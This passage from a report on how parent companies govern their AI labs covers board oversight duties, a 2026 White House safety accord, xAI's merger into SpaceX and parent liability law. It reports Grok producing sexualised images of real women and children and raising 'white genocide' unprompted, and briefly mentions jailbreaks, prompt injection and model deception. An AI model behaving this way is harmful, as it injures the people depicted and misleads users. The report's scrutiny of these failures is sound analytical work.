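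The opposing lawyer could quote Pichai's description of the lab's models as "a foundation for everything we do". If the same models run Search, Cloud and the Gemini app, a severe failure could damage all of them at once, and the group's other products, such as phones, matter little. Delaware's courts also haven't limited the duty to firms with one product. A judge allowed a suit over aircraft safety to proceed against the directors of Boeing, which also has a large defence business. The SolarWinds argument is getting weaker too, because a lab that skips a promised test may now be breaking the law under California's SB-53.

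The case for treating severe AI risks as central is probably stronger at Alphabet and Meta than at Amazon, whose own models matter less to its business. No court has decided the question for any of them.

Even if shareholders won on this point, the duty would require little of directors. A board that assigns AI risk to a committee, hears reports every quarter and records its discussions has very likely met the duty, even if it then approves a launch that ends badly. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and the duty does not directly help people whom a model injures.

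These suits can still change how a group works. Shareholders accused Alphabet's directors of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. In a 2025 settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The same year, Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors went to trial in a suit over Facebook's privacy failures and settled on the second day, so they did not have to testify about what the board had known. A stand-alone lab owned by a few private investors is less likely to face this pressure.

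### Which committees cover AI

Microsoft has given responsible AI to its Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee, which divides its time between that and other subjects, including climate policy and human rights. At Meta, the audit and risk oversight committee covers the company's main risks, and another committee covers privacy. Amazon's board has a security committee, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng joined the board in 2024. Alphabet's audit and compliance committee handled most major risks before the 2025 settlement.

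A committee that covers AI may spend most of its time on copyright, bias or privacy, which already bring lawsuits. Minutes would show how often the directors discuss biological weapons or loss of control, but companies do not publish minutes.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model's release. The committee's members do not also have to oversee a shopping business. A parent's board could create a similar committee for its lab. But specialisation does not guarantee that directors hear what they need to know. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI, which had no business besides AI, and reportedly learned about Microsoft's test in India only by chance.

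Alphabet also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google senior managers and Alphabet board members. According to Google, it gives "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI. Its topics include technical safety and security, spreading the benefits widely, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. The council gives some directors regular contact with the people who run Google and lets them discuss dangers that have not yet appeared in any product.

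Google describes the council as a complement to the forums that review launches, so it can release a model without the council's approval. The council can only make recommendations about AGI technology, which the Ethics Board that DeepMind's founders negotiated in 2014 was supposed to control. Its mixed membership is also a drawback, because managers who want to build AGI quickly help write the advice that the parent's board receives about the risks. Directors would hear a more independent view if they sometimes met the lab's testers without those managers.

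### What shareholders can do about a passive board

Shareholders who think a board is neglecting AI can put a proposal to the annual meeting. In 2024 a union-backed proposal at Amazon for a new board committee on AI won about a tenth of the votes. Later that year a proposal at Microsoft for a report on how the company obtains data to train its models won about a third. Neither company has a controlling shareholder, so these votes are a fairly good measure of investors' views.

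Alphabet's founders hold 52% of the votes, so a proposal they vote against fails even if three-quarters of the other votes support it, since that is only 36% of the total. The yearly proposal to give each Alphabet share one vote has come close to that level, usually winning around 30% of the total, which is well over half of the votes the founders do not hold. Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal at Meta in the same way.

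Most shareholder proposals are non-binding, so the board can ignore even one that passes. Directors rarely ignore a majority, though, because investors may vote against them the following year. Other investors can't remove directors this way if a founder's votes decide who sits on the board.

Shareholders have also lost some help from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States. In the past, a company that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot usually asked the SEC's staff whether they objected. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 season. Companies could then exclude proposals more easily, unless the investors behind them were willing to go to court.

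### The White House accord

Founders give more weight to a request from the White House than to one from a pension fund. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Pichai, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nobody signed for Microsoft or Amazon.

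webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers of controls that the companies promised. In the first layer, staff monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both during training and after release. An internal team then makes sure that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. Finally, an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all three and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The wording comes from the longer quotations in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

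This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board at the top. The committee would also hear from the staff who operate the controls, which could give testers the direct contact with directors that they often lack. Because monitoring covers training, the committee might learn about a dangerous model before any launch review.

The quoted text assigns duties to each "company" without distinguishing a lab from its parent. In September, Pichai signed for Google and Musk for xAI, both of which belong to larger groups. By December the White House was listing SpaceX instead of xAI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A committee of independent directors makes sense mainly at the parent, because a division has no board and the parent can replace a subsidiary's directors. The text therefore most likely requires Alphabet, Meta and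 SpaceX to each provide the committee. The White House could clarify this by specifying which board it means.

If the duty does fall on the parent, the committee can see how the whole group uses the lab's models and can question the chief executive who controls the lab's budget. But its members also have a duty to advance the group's interests, and at all three companies the founders' votes can keep them on the board or remove them. At Meta, Zuckerberg also chairs the board. "Independent" here means independent of management, which is easier to arrange than independence from a controlling founder.

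The September text had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on several, which appear in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
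| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, a weaker promise than the others. The meeting has the same deadline as the minimum standards, so a committee that meets on time may have little to examine except plans. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Directors could not learn much from a meeting until after the auditor's first report, perhaps later in 2027.

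The accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and Zuckerberg called it "a start". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much, while a colleague, Shri Narayanan, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

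The accord could nevertheless have legal effects through the duty of oversight. Directors who receive regular reports from testers and auditors can no longer say they weren't told about a problem. If they then do nothing, shareholders can argue that they knowingly ignored a warning. A cautious company lawyer might make the reports vaguer in response. The committee could guard against this by asking for the auditor's original findings as well as management's summary.

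Meta has already had a much stricter committee of this kind, for privacy. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion and required it to set up an independent privacy committee on its board.

| | FTC's 2019 privacy settlement | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A federal order, with penalties for breaking it | Voluntary |
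| Choice of committee members | By an independent nominating committee | No procedure in the published terms |
| Removal of members | Needs a supermajority vote | No procedure in the published terms |
| Outside assessor | Reports to the committee every quarter | Reports to the committee, with no date for the first report |
| Chief executive | Must certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties for a false statement | Signed the accord |

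The FTC's terms show that a government can give outside directors some protection from a controlling founder, but they did not prevent every failure. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order, partly because the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusation. The regulator knew about those gaps because the assessor had looked for them and had to report the results, but the accord does not clearly require such reporting to a regulator. As described, the auditors' reports go to the board committee, so the public will learn of a bad one only if the company chooses to publish it.

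### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has also tried oversight from outside its board of directors. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, consists of academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians who review the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Two days after the AI accord, it published an open letter to people building AI. The Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) takes the position stated in its title. The Oversight Board has an interest in recommending the kind of work it does, but it also has six years of experience with a powerful founder.

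The funding arrangement for Facebook's Oversight Board is worth copying. Facebook put $130 million into a trust at the start, so its chief executive could not stop the board's salaries at short notice. The company still decides whether to add more when the money runs low. An AI committee could use a similar trust to pay for its own experts and tests.

The Oversight Board found it harder to get information. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven of them. Later that year the Wall Street Journal revealed how far a programme called cross-check protected famous users from the ordinary rules. The Oversight Board then said Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about the programme. A body that reviews AI models would need the right to examine test records and speak to staff directly, because it can't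 ask managers the right questions unless it already knows roughly what they have left out.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it may reject the board's advice on policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. The board could still rule on posts, but under rules that Meta had rewritten without its involvement. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a reviewer who can block an individual model but cannot stop the parent company from raising the level of danger at which models need review.

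Timing is a greater problem for AI than for social media. A ruling two months later can restore a post that Facebook wrongly removed, but it can't recall a model's weights once a company has released them for anyone to download. A reviewer of severe risks therefore has to see the test results before release, and the company has to hold the launch until the reviewer decides.

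## What changed when xAI became part of SpaceX?

Comparing a lab before and after a larger company buys it can show how a parent affects the lab's safety. xAI is the most recent case. SpaceX took it over in February 2026 and began selling shares to the public four months later, so outsiders can now read about the lab's losses and lawsuits in filings that carry legal penalties for false statements. But the comparison is flawed because Elon Musk controlled both companies before the deal and controls the combined one now.

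### Two mergers and a share sale

xAI bought the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its share sale. The second deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, and the sale raised about $85.7 billion, as the company reported in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

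Because Musk controlled all three businesses, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if the three had always been one company. The 2025 accounts therefore show the profits of Starlink, its satellite internet service, alongside xAI's losses. But xAI was still raising most of its money from outside investors and lenders that year, and Starlink's profits have been fully available to it only since February 2026.

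### Starlink's profits and the AI segment's spending

SpaceX reports its results in three segments: Space (rockets), Connectivity (mostly Starlink) and AI. The AI segment combines xAI, X and the data centres, and SpaceX has since renamed it "Super Intelligence". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the operating results below for 2025 and early 2026. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compiled the 2025 revenue, and the first-quarter revenue comes from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Later figures come from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

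| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | Connectivity operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.8 billion | Loss of $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.6 billion | Loss of $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | Profit of about $0.4 billion together with Space | $2.4 billion |

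The last AI figure is the group's operating profit of $2.79 billion minus Connectivity's. If the rocket business lost money again, as it did in 2025 and early 2026, the AI segment alone earned more than $0.4 billion.

The AI segment also takes most of the group's capital spending. It accounted for $12.7 billion in 2025, about 61% of the total. In the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for $7.7 billion out of $10.1 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. By the third quarter, its capital spending had reached $16.4 billion, or 84% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

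In Stein's terms, this could be winner-picking or a founder's pet project. The third-quarter results favour winner-picking, but they don't show that Grok is the winner. The segment's revenue includes rent from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity, and sales from Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX bought. In the second quarter, one buyer, which SpaceX called "Customer B", accounted for 19.5% of the group's revenue, and The Next Web thought the figure suggested this was Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from the segment totals whether Grok makes or loses money, or how much SpaceX would lose by holding back a new version.

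The merger and the share sale removed lack of money as an excuse for weak safety work. SpaceX's capital spending averaged about $213 million a day in the third quarter. A hundred safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, or about half of one day's capital spending.

However, investors now expect a lot from the AI segment. Analysts cited by Gerut expect SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. A company with that much debt has less freedom to withhold a finished model from sale, though rent from other labs would offset part of the loss.

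### Musk's votes

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. A Class A share, the kind the public can buy, carries one vote, and a Class B share carries ten. Someone who owns all the Class B shares therefore has a majority of the votes once those shares make up more than one-eleventh of all shares.

SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.3% of the votes if the banks running the share sale took up their option on extra shares, which they did in full. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk could keep choosing most of the directors even if his share of the combined vote fell below half, as long as he still held most of the Class B votes. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*, a brief for investors, quotes a description of his removal as "effectively a self-vote".

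Because one person holds more than 82% of the votes, SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and it told investors that it intended to use the exemptions for such companies. That person can outvote all other shareholders combined, whereas Alphabet's two founders would lose control of their company if they disagreed.

Shareholders who can't outvote Musk may also find it hard to sue. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, soon after a Delaware judge voided Musk's pay package at Tesla. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before suing on the company's behalf. At the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was reportedly seeking, 3% would be worth more than $52 billion. Three days before trading began, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members include public pension funds,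 wrote to SpaceX with concerns about its combination of governance rules and limits on shareholder lawsuits. Because SpaceX is now incorporated in Texas, Delaware's duty of oversight does not apply to its directors.

Concentrated control could still make the lab safer. Musk has warned about AI for years, and in September 2026 he supported Dario Amodei's proposal for a joint slowdown. If he decided to delay Grok, no fund manager could stop him. But he already had that power at xAI before the merger, and he was in charge there during the lab's worst known safety failure.

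### The Grok images

Around the turn of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. WIRED reported that Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of women and children, which spread widely on X. At least 37 US attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it protect the people affected. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and British and European regulators opened investigations. xAI first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers and later said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes.

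All of this began before SpaceX owned xAI, and xAI's earlier merger with X explains more of it than the SpaceX acquisition does. When an image generator and a social network have separate owners, a user has to move an image from one to the other, and either owner can refuse it. On X, people could ask Grok for an image in a public reply, and everyone could see the result there. Grok's reviewers needed to consider that combination, much as Chrome's developers had to consider what Gemini could do with a browser.

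xAI had also chosen to sell a less restricted product. In the prospectus, SpaceX describes a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, and accepts that they carry heightened risks, including explicit content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It says the modes give users more flexibility and control. Users who want that may well value it, but the people in the photographs had not agreed to anything.

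SpaceX inherited the legal and regulatory consequences. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began a large inquiry into whether the AI segment had broken European privacy law when Grok processed people's data on X, including children's. In the United States, several people have filed proposed class actions over the images. SpaceX told investors that regulators' sanctions could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". It also warned that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores if it broke their content rules.

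In its first quarterly report, in August 2026, SpaceX said it had set aside $354 million for litigation losses (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The legal disputes in the report covered Grok's sexualised images, privacy, patents and content moderation (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). Swift gives one total for all of them, so Grok's images could account for most of the money or very little.

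The reserve is also a poor measure of the harm. A company sets money aside only for losses that are probable and that it can reasonably estimate. An early-stage investigation usually adds nothing to the reserve, however serious the accusation, and neither do victims who never sue. At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX spends $354 million on capital projects in less than two days, so a sum that small gives Musk little financial reason to change how his lab reviews a launch.

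### Can Grok's troubles reach rockets and satellites?

A scandal over Grok could do much more damage to SpaceX if it harmed Starlink. Starlink needs permission from telecommunications regulators in every country it serves, and SpaceX acknowledges that they can refuse or delay permission, or attach conditions to it. Starlink's licence may give a government angry about Grok more leverage than a fine would.

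Brazil has already used one of Musk's companies to put pressure on another. In August 2024, a Supreme Court judge froze the Brazilian bank accounts of SpaceX's Starlink because X had not paid its fines. The next month, the court transferred about 11 million reais (roughly $2 million) from Starlink to the treasury. X and SpaceX were then separate companies with Musk as their common owner, so SpaceX was at risk of being penalized for X's conduct even before the mergers. That risk may be greater now, because a regulator no longer has to argue that the two companies are part of the same group.

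If a country with 500,000 Starlink subscribers withdrew Starlink's licence because of Grok, SpaceX would lose $396 million in revenue a year, based on the early 2026 worldwide average of $66 a month per subscriber. That is more than it has set aside for all the group's lawsuits. This gives SpaceX a reason to restrain Grok that xAI did not have as a separate company. The incentive is strongest for harms that anger foreign governments, such as sexual images of their citizens. It would do less to make SpaceX pay for biological-weapons testing, since regulators would have no visible harm to respond to before a catastrophe happened.

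SpaceX's launch business is harder to penalize for xAI's conduct. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, reviews the safety and environmental effects of a flight and has no obvious reason to consider a chatbot. American procurement rules let an official who bans a contractor extend the ban to its affiliates, but the Pentagon and NASA depend on SpaceX's rockets, so a ban would hurt them as well. When Donald Trump and Musk fell out in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts but did not.

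The government's dependence on SpaceX might protect xAI from punishment over Grok. An official who would readily act against a small AI company may hesitate to act against xAI because its parent launches the country's military satellites, even if nobody at SpaceX asks for leniency. The muted public reaction to Google's Pentagon agreement suggested a similar effect.

The businesses also share their finances. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March 2026, and if it broke the terms of its loans, lenders could demand early repayment. A severe enough loss in AI could therefore leave less money for rockets. At present, the bigger practical effect is that the businesses compete for investment, and AI gets far more of it.

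Joining SpaceX also created a danger that xAI did not face in quite the same form as a stand-alone lab, which is that someone might connect Grok to the company's satellites. SpaceX operates a very large fleet and warned in its prospectus that a cyberattack might disable many of its satellites, and could even set off a chain of collisions that made some orbits unusable. It separately acknowledged that its AI models and tools bring new weaknesses, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions in what a model reads). Nothing public indicates that Grok can control a satellite. But a company that runs both should decide who may connect them before an engineer does it to save time, and whoever reviews Grok would need to know enough about satellites to recognise a dangerous connection.

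### A letter to investors

In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus, four nonprofits warned prospective investors about what they called "unpriced risks" at xAI. They were Encode AI, The Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Guidelight AI Standards, a new organisation founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley.

The groups wanted SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, which they thought was unclear after SpaceX agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If xAI did continue, they wanted it to publish a safety and governance plan. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" of the frontier developers, and that its incidents were "far out of proportion to its market share". Besides the images, the letter cited an episode in which Grok brought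 up "white genocide" to users who had not asked about it. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED.

In its prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it intended to keep spending heavily on its AI products and that a shortage of chips could impair its ability to train models. This suggested that it would keep developing frontier models, which it confirmed in September by releasing Grok 4.7.

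However, SpaceX's risk disclosures are a poor substitute for a safety plan. A prospectus describes how investors might lose money, so SpaceX discusses deepfakes and "AI deception" as possible causes of fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A safety plan would set out which tests the lab runs, what result would stop a launch and who could overrule the testers. Investors might want to know this too, but securities law pushes companies more to list their hazards than to explain how they control them.

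A second group, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission four days after the shares began trading. It said SpaceX had failed to disclose that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or that Musk had posted in March that the lab was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC also asked whether SpaceX should have written down xAI's value. SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had earlier advised investors to be wary of them. SpaceX had mentioned "changes in personnel" and reorganisations in its AI business, but that wording gave readers little reason to think most of the founders had left.

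The departures matter for safety as well as for the share price. A lab that loses most of its founders in two months can lose informal knowledge with them, such as which tests a previous model nearly failed. An owner rebuilding the lab can also put safety reviewers where they should have been from the start. Neither the complaint nor SpaceX's wording indicates whether xAI lost such knowledge or gave its safety reviewers a better position.

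### Safety rules and staff before and after

xAI published a new version of its safety framework on 31 December 2025, about five weeks before the merger. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the lab sorts the behaviour it tests into three categories. Abuse potential covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Concerning propensities include a tendency to deceive users, and dual-use capabilities include skill at cyberattacks. The lab explains that one behaviour can matter for some dangers and not others. Better hacking skills make a rogue AI more dangerous, for example, but hardly change the risk of a bioterrorist attack.

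California's SB-53 took effect the next day. Its requirement to publish a framework is a more likely reason for the new version than the approaching merger.

xAI had few people to carry out these rules. The investors' letter cited a Washington Post report that xAI had "two or three" people working on safety in January 2026. Even if that count left out engineers who did safety work part-time, it was tiny for a lab with a gigawatt of computing capacity. No comparable count from after the merger is known, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of SpaceX's money has gone to this team.

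Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the lab and SpaceX in June 2026, saying that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. Kim now heads a think tank focused on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He says he repeatedly criticised xAI for failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok, and that he feared the model would encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), an account of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. Neither company had commented when the site published its account. The claims concern xAI before the merger, and no court has yet tested them.

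The best evidence for comparing xAI before and after the merger is a pair of report cards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on subjects such as risk assessment and governance. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, placed xAI in a group well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

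Meta's rise accounts for one of the three places xAI fell in the ranking, but the institute also described xAI as having deteriorated. The grades can't isolate SpaceX's influence, because the image affair and the founders' departure happened in the same months as the merger. They still count against the idea that joining a rich parent company quickly improves a lab's safety.

There have been some improvements. The letter's signatories acknowledged that xAI had expanded an agreement with the White House that lets the government test the lab's models before release. They also wrote that the lab's record had not "foreclosed a better future for the company". *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported safety upgrades in the September model.

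### What a rocket company could teach a lab

The most promising argument for the merger is that SpaceX already works under strict safety regulation. It can't launch a rocket without a licence from the FAA, or decide for itself that a rocket is ready to fly again after a failure. Several test flights of Starship, its largest rocket, have ended in what the FAA classed as mishaps. Each time, SpaceX led an investigation and proposed corrections. Before Starship could fly again, the FAA had to approve the corrections, check that SpaceX had made them, and conclude that the fault did not affect public safety.

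After the Grok images, by contrast, xAI chose its own corrections in most of the world and decided when they were good enough. It needed someone else's agreement to bring Grok back only where a government had blocked it.

SpaceX therefore employs people who know how to reconstruct a failure, find its cause and persuade a sceptical official that they have fixed it. They could help xAI, which had two or three safety staff. But they learned those skills under the FAA, which can ground SpaceX's rockets, and no American agency has similar power over Grok. SpaceX's prospectus presents FAA requirements mostly as a source of delay and cost, as companies usually do when describing regulation to investors. Its managers seem unlikely to adopt such requirements for Grok voluntarily.

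SpaceX's engineering methods could also work badly for AI. The company learns quickly by flying prototypes that may explode, which is reasonable when officials have cleared the sea and airspace below. But a chatbot on X operates among the public, so if a lab releases an unfinished model there to see what goes wrong, the public is exposed to its failures.

Stock-market disclosure may have a more dependable effect, because the law requires it whatever Musk prefers. Every quarter, SpaceX's lawyers and accountants must ask the lab what happened so they can decide whether new complaints about Grok are likely to cost money. Head office therefore learns bad news that a small private company might never have written down. As a private company, xAI did not have to publish its losses, its legal reserves or the fact that it had been shut out of markets.

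SpaceX reports Grok, X and the data centres as one segment, so growing data-centre rent from other labs can hide a decline at its own lab. It also doesn't have to report how many people test its models or how often managers overrule those testers. SpaceX could adopt a more useful practice from its rocket business and treat a serious Grok failure as a mishap. It would switch off the feature involved, investigate, and turn it back on only after an outside examiner had confirmed the repair.

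## Who is legally responsible, the lab or the parent?

When an AI model injures someone, the victim has to decide which company to sue. In Grok's case, that could be xAI or SpaceX. Regulators face a similar choice when they enforce the new AI laws. Who is held liable affects safety as well as compensation, because a parent that never has to pay for its lab's accidents has less reason to prevent them.

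### How limited liability protects a parent

A company's shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested in it. This rule, called limited liability, protects a parent company like any other shareholder. When a company owes more than it has, some of its creditors go unpaid, including people it has injured. If a lab is a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets and causes $10 billion of damage, the victims can take the $2 billion, but they can't collect the rest from the parent's other businesses unless they find a way around the rule.

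Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the parent liable for its subsidiary's debts, but they usually do so only when the parent has abused the separation, for example by mixing the two companies' money or committing fraud. Dividing a business into small companies does not by itself make the owner liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies that Carlton owned, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court ruled that inadequate insurance alone was not a reason to make Carlton pay personally.

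An unincorporated division gives its company no liability shield, because it is legally part of that company. Someone injured by a model from Meta Superintelligence Labs can sue Meta itself and could collect a judgment from its advertising profits. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so Alphabet does have a shield. This protects Alphabet little in practice, because Google earns nearly all of the group's revenue and could pay almost any award itself. SpaceX benefits more from its shield because xAI is a separate subsidiary with large debts and a history of losses.

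Limited liability also complicates the case for giving a lab more independence. A separate company with its own directors and a golden share might find it easier to refuse a launch. But the separation would also prevent people harmed by the lab from collecting damages from the parent. To get both independence and compensation, a government could require the parent to guarantee the lab's debts or the lab to carry a large amount of insurance.

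### When a parent is liable for its own conduct

Victims can also argue that the parent itself did something wrong, which doesn't require piercing the veil. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had owned a company that ran a chemical plant in Michigan. Under the federal Superfund law, anyone who operated a polluted site may have to pay for the cleanup. The Supreme Court held that a parent that owns and supervises a subsidiary counts as an operator only if it also managed the facility's pollution, including waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

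The Court accepted that one person can be an officer of both companies, and presumed that such a person acts for the subsidiary when running its business. It was more concerned about an environmental affairs manager who worked only for the parent but had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. It sent the case back to the lower courts to examine his role.

If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, SpaceX would not be liable just because Elon Musk makes decisions for both companies. A victim would have a stronger case if a SpaceX executive with no job at xAI had decided which safeguards Grok needed.

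A parent's budget decisions can also make it liable. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed the parent's budget cuts for poor training and safety. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent can be liable if it imposes a budget strategy in disregard of its subsidiary's interests and could foresee the injury. An ordinary tight budget is not enough. A parent that fixed a launch date and then took away the chips its lab needed for testing might face a similar claim.

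English courts ask how far the parent involved itself in the dangerous activity. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said that waste from a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued both the Zambian subsidiary that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court let the claim against Vedanta proceed in England. Vedanta had publicly taken responsibility for environmental standards throughout the group, and the court reasoned that a parent might owe a duty of care because it claims to supervise its subsidiaries, even if it doesn't do so. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether Vedanta was at fault.

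Under these rules, a parent takes on more legal risk when it gets involved in safety. Suppose the lab with $2 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing the $10 billion accident. A parent that stays out of safety decisions can lose only the lab, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. If the parent takes charge and halves the risk, the public's expected damage falls from $10 million to $5 million a year. But the parent may have to pay for all of it, so its expected loss could rise to $5 million. Its lawyers might sensibly advise it to stay out of safety decisions, unless an accident could also hurt it in other ways, such as the loss of Starlink's licences.

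### Pollution after Bestfoods

The Bestfoods decision also gave economists a way to measure whether liability changes a parent's behaviour. Before the decision in 1998, federal courts in different US regions disagreed about when a parent had to pay for its subsidiary's clean-up. Some already protected parents well, so the decision changed little there. Others had held parents liable more readily, so parents with subsidiaries in those regions suddenly became safer from lawsuits.

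Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups using the toxic emissions that factories report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They measured how much emissions changed after the decision at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, and subtracted the change at other subsidiaries over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national recession. It can still mislead if emissions in the two groups would have diverged without the decision.

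Emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. The estimate varied between drafts, from 10% in an early abstract to 5.9% in a later working paper, but it was always an increase. The factories did not seem to be producing more. Akey and Appel found that the factories were investing less in pollution-reducing technology, and reported in the early abstract that subsidiaries had become 12% to 25% less likely to carry out certain kinds of pollution reduction.

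The favoured explanation is moral hazard, taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The effect varied with how close firms were to insolvency and how they paid their executives. A company near insolvency has little left to lose from a large clean-up bill, and its creditors and the public bear the rest.

The study is good evidence that parents respond to liability, and that a parent with a better legal shield can respond by cutting precautions while production stays the same. Safety testing is an AI lab's closest equivalent to pollution control, and a parent might cut it for the same reason.

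The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Factories release chemicals every year, and the Superfund law can make polluters pay even if they were not careless. Severe AI accidents are rare, and a victim may have to prove both that the model caused the harm and that its developer was at fault. If parents already expect to pay little for AI accidents, removing their liability would change their behaviour less. But nobody tracks the tests a lab skips the way the government collects data on emissions, so a parent could cut testing with less risk of being noticed. The study also compares subsidiaries with each other, and most of the large AI labs are divisions, whose parents have no liability protection to gain.

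### California's SB-53

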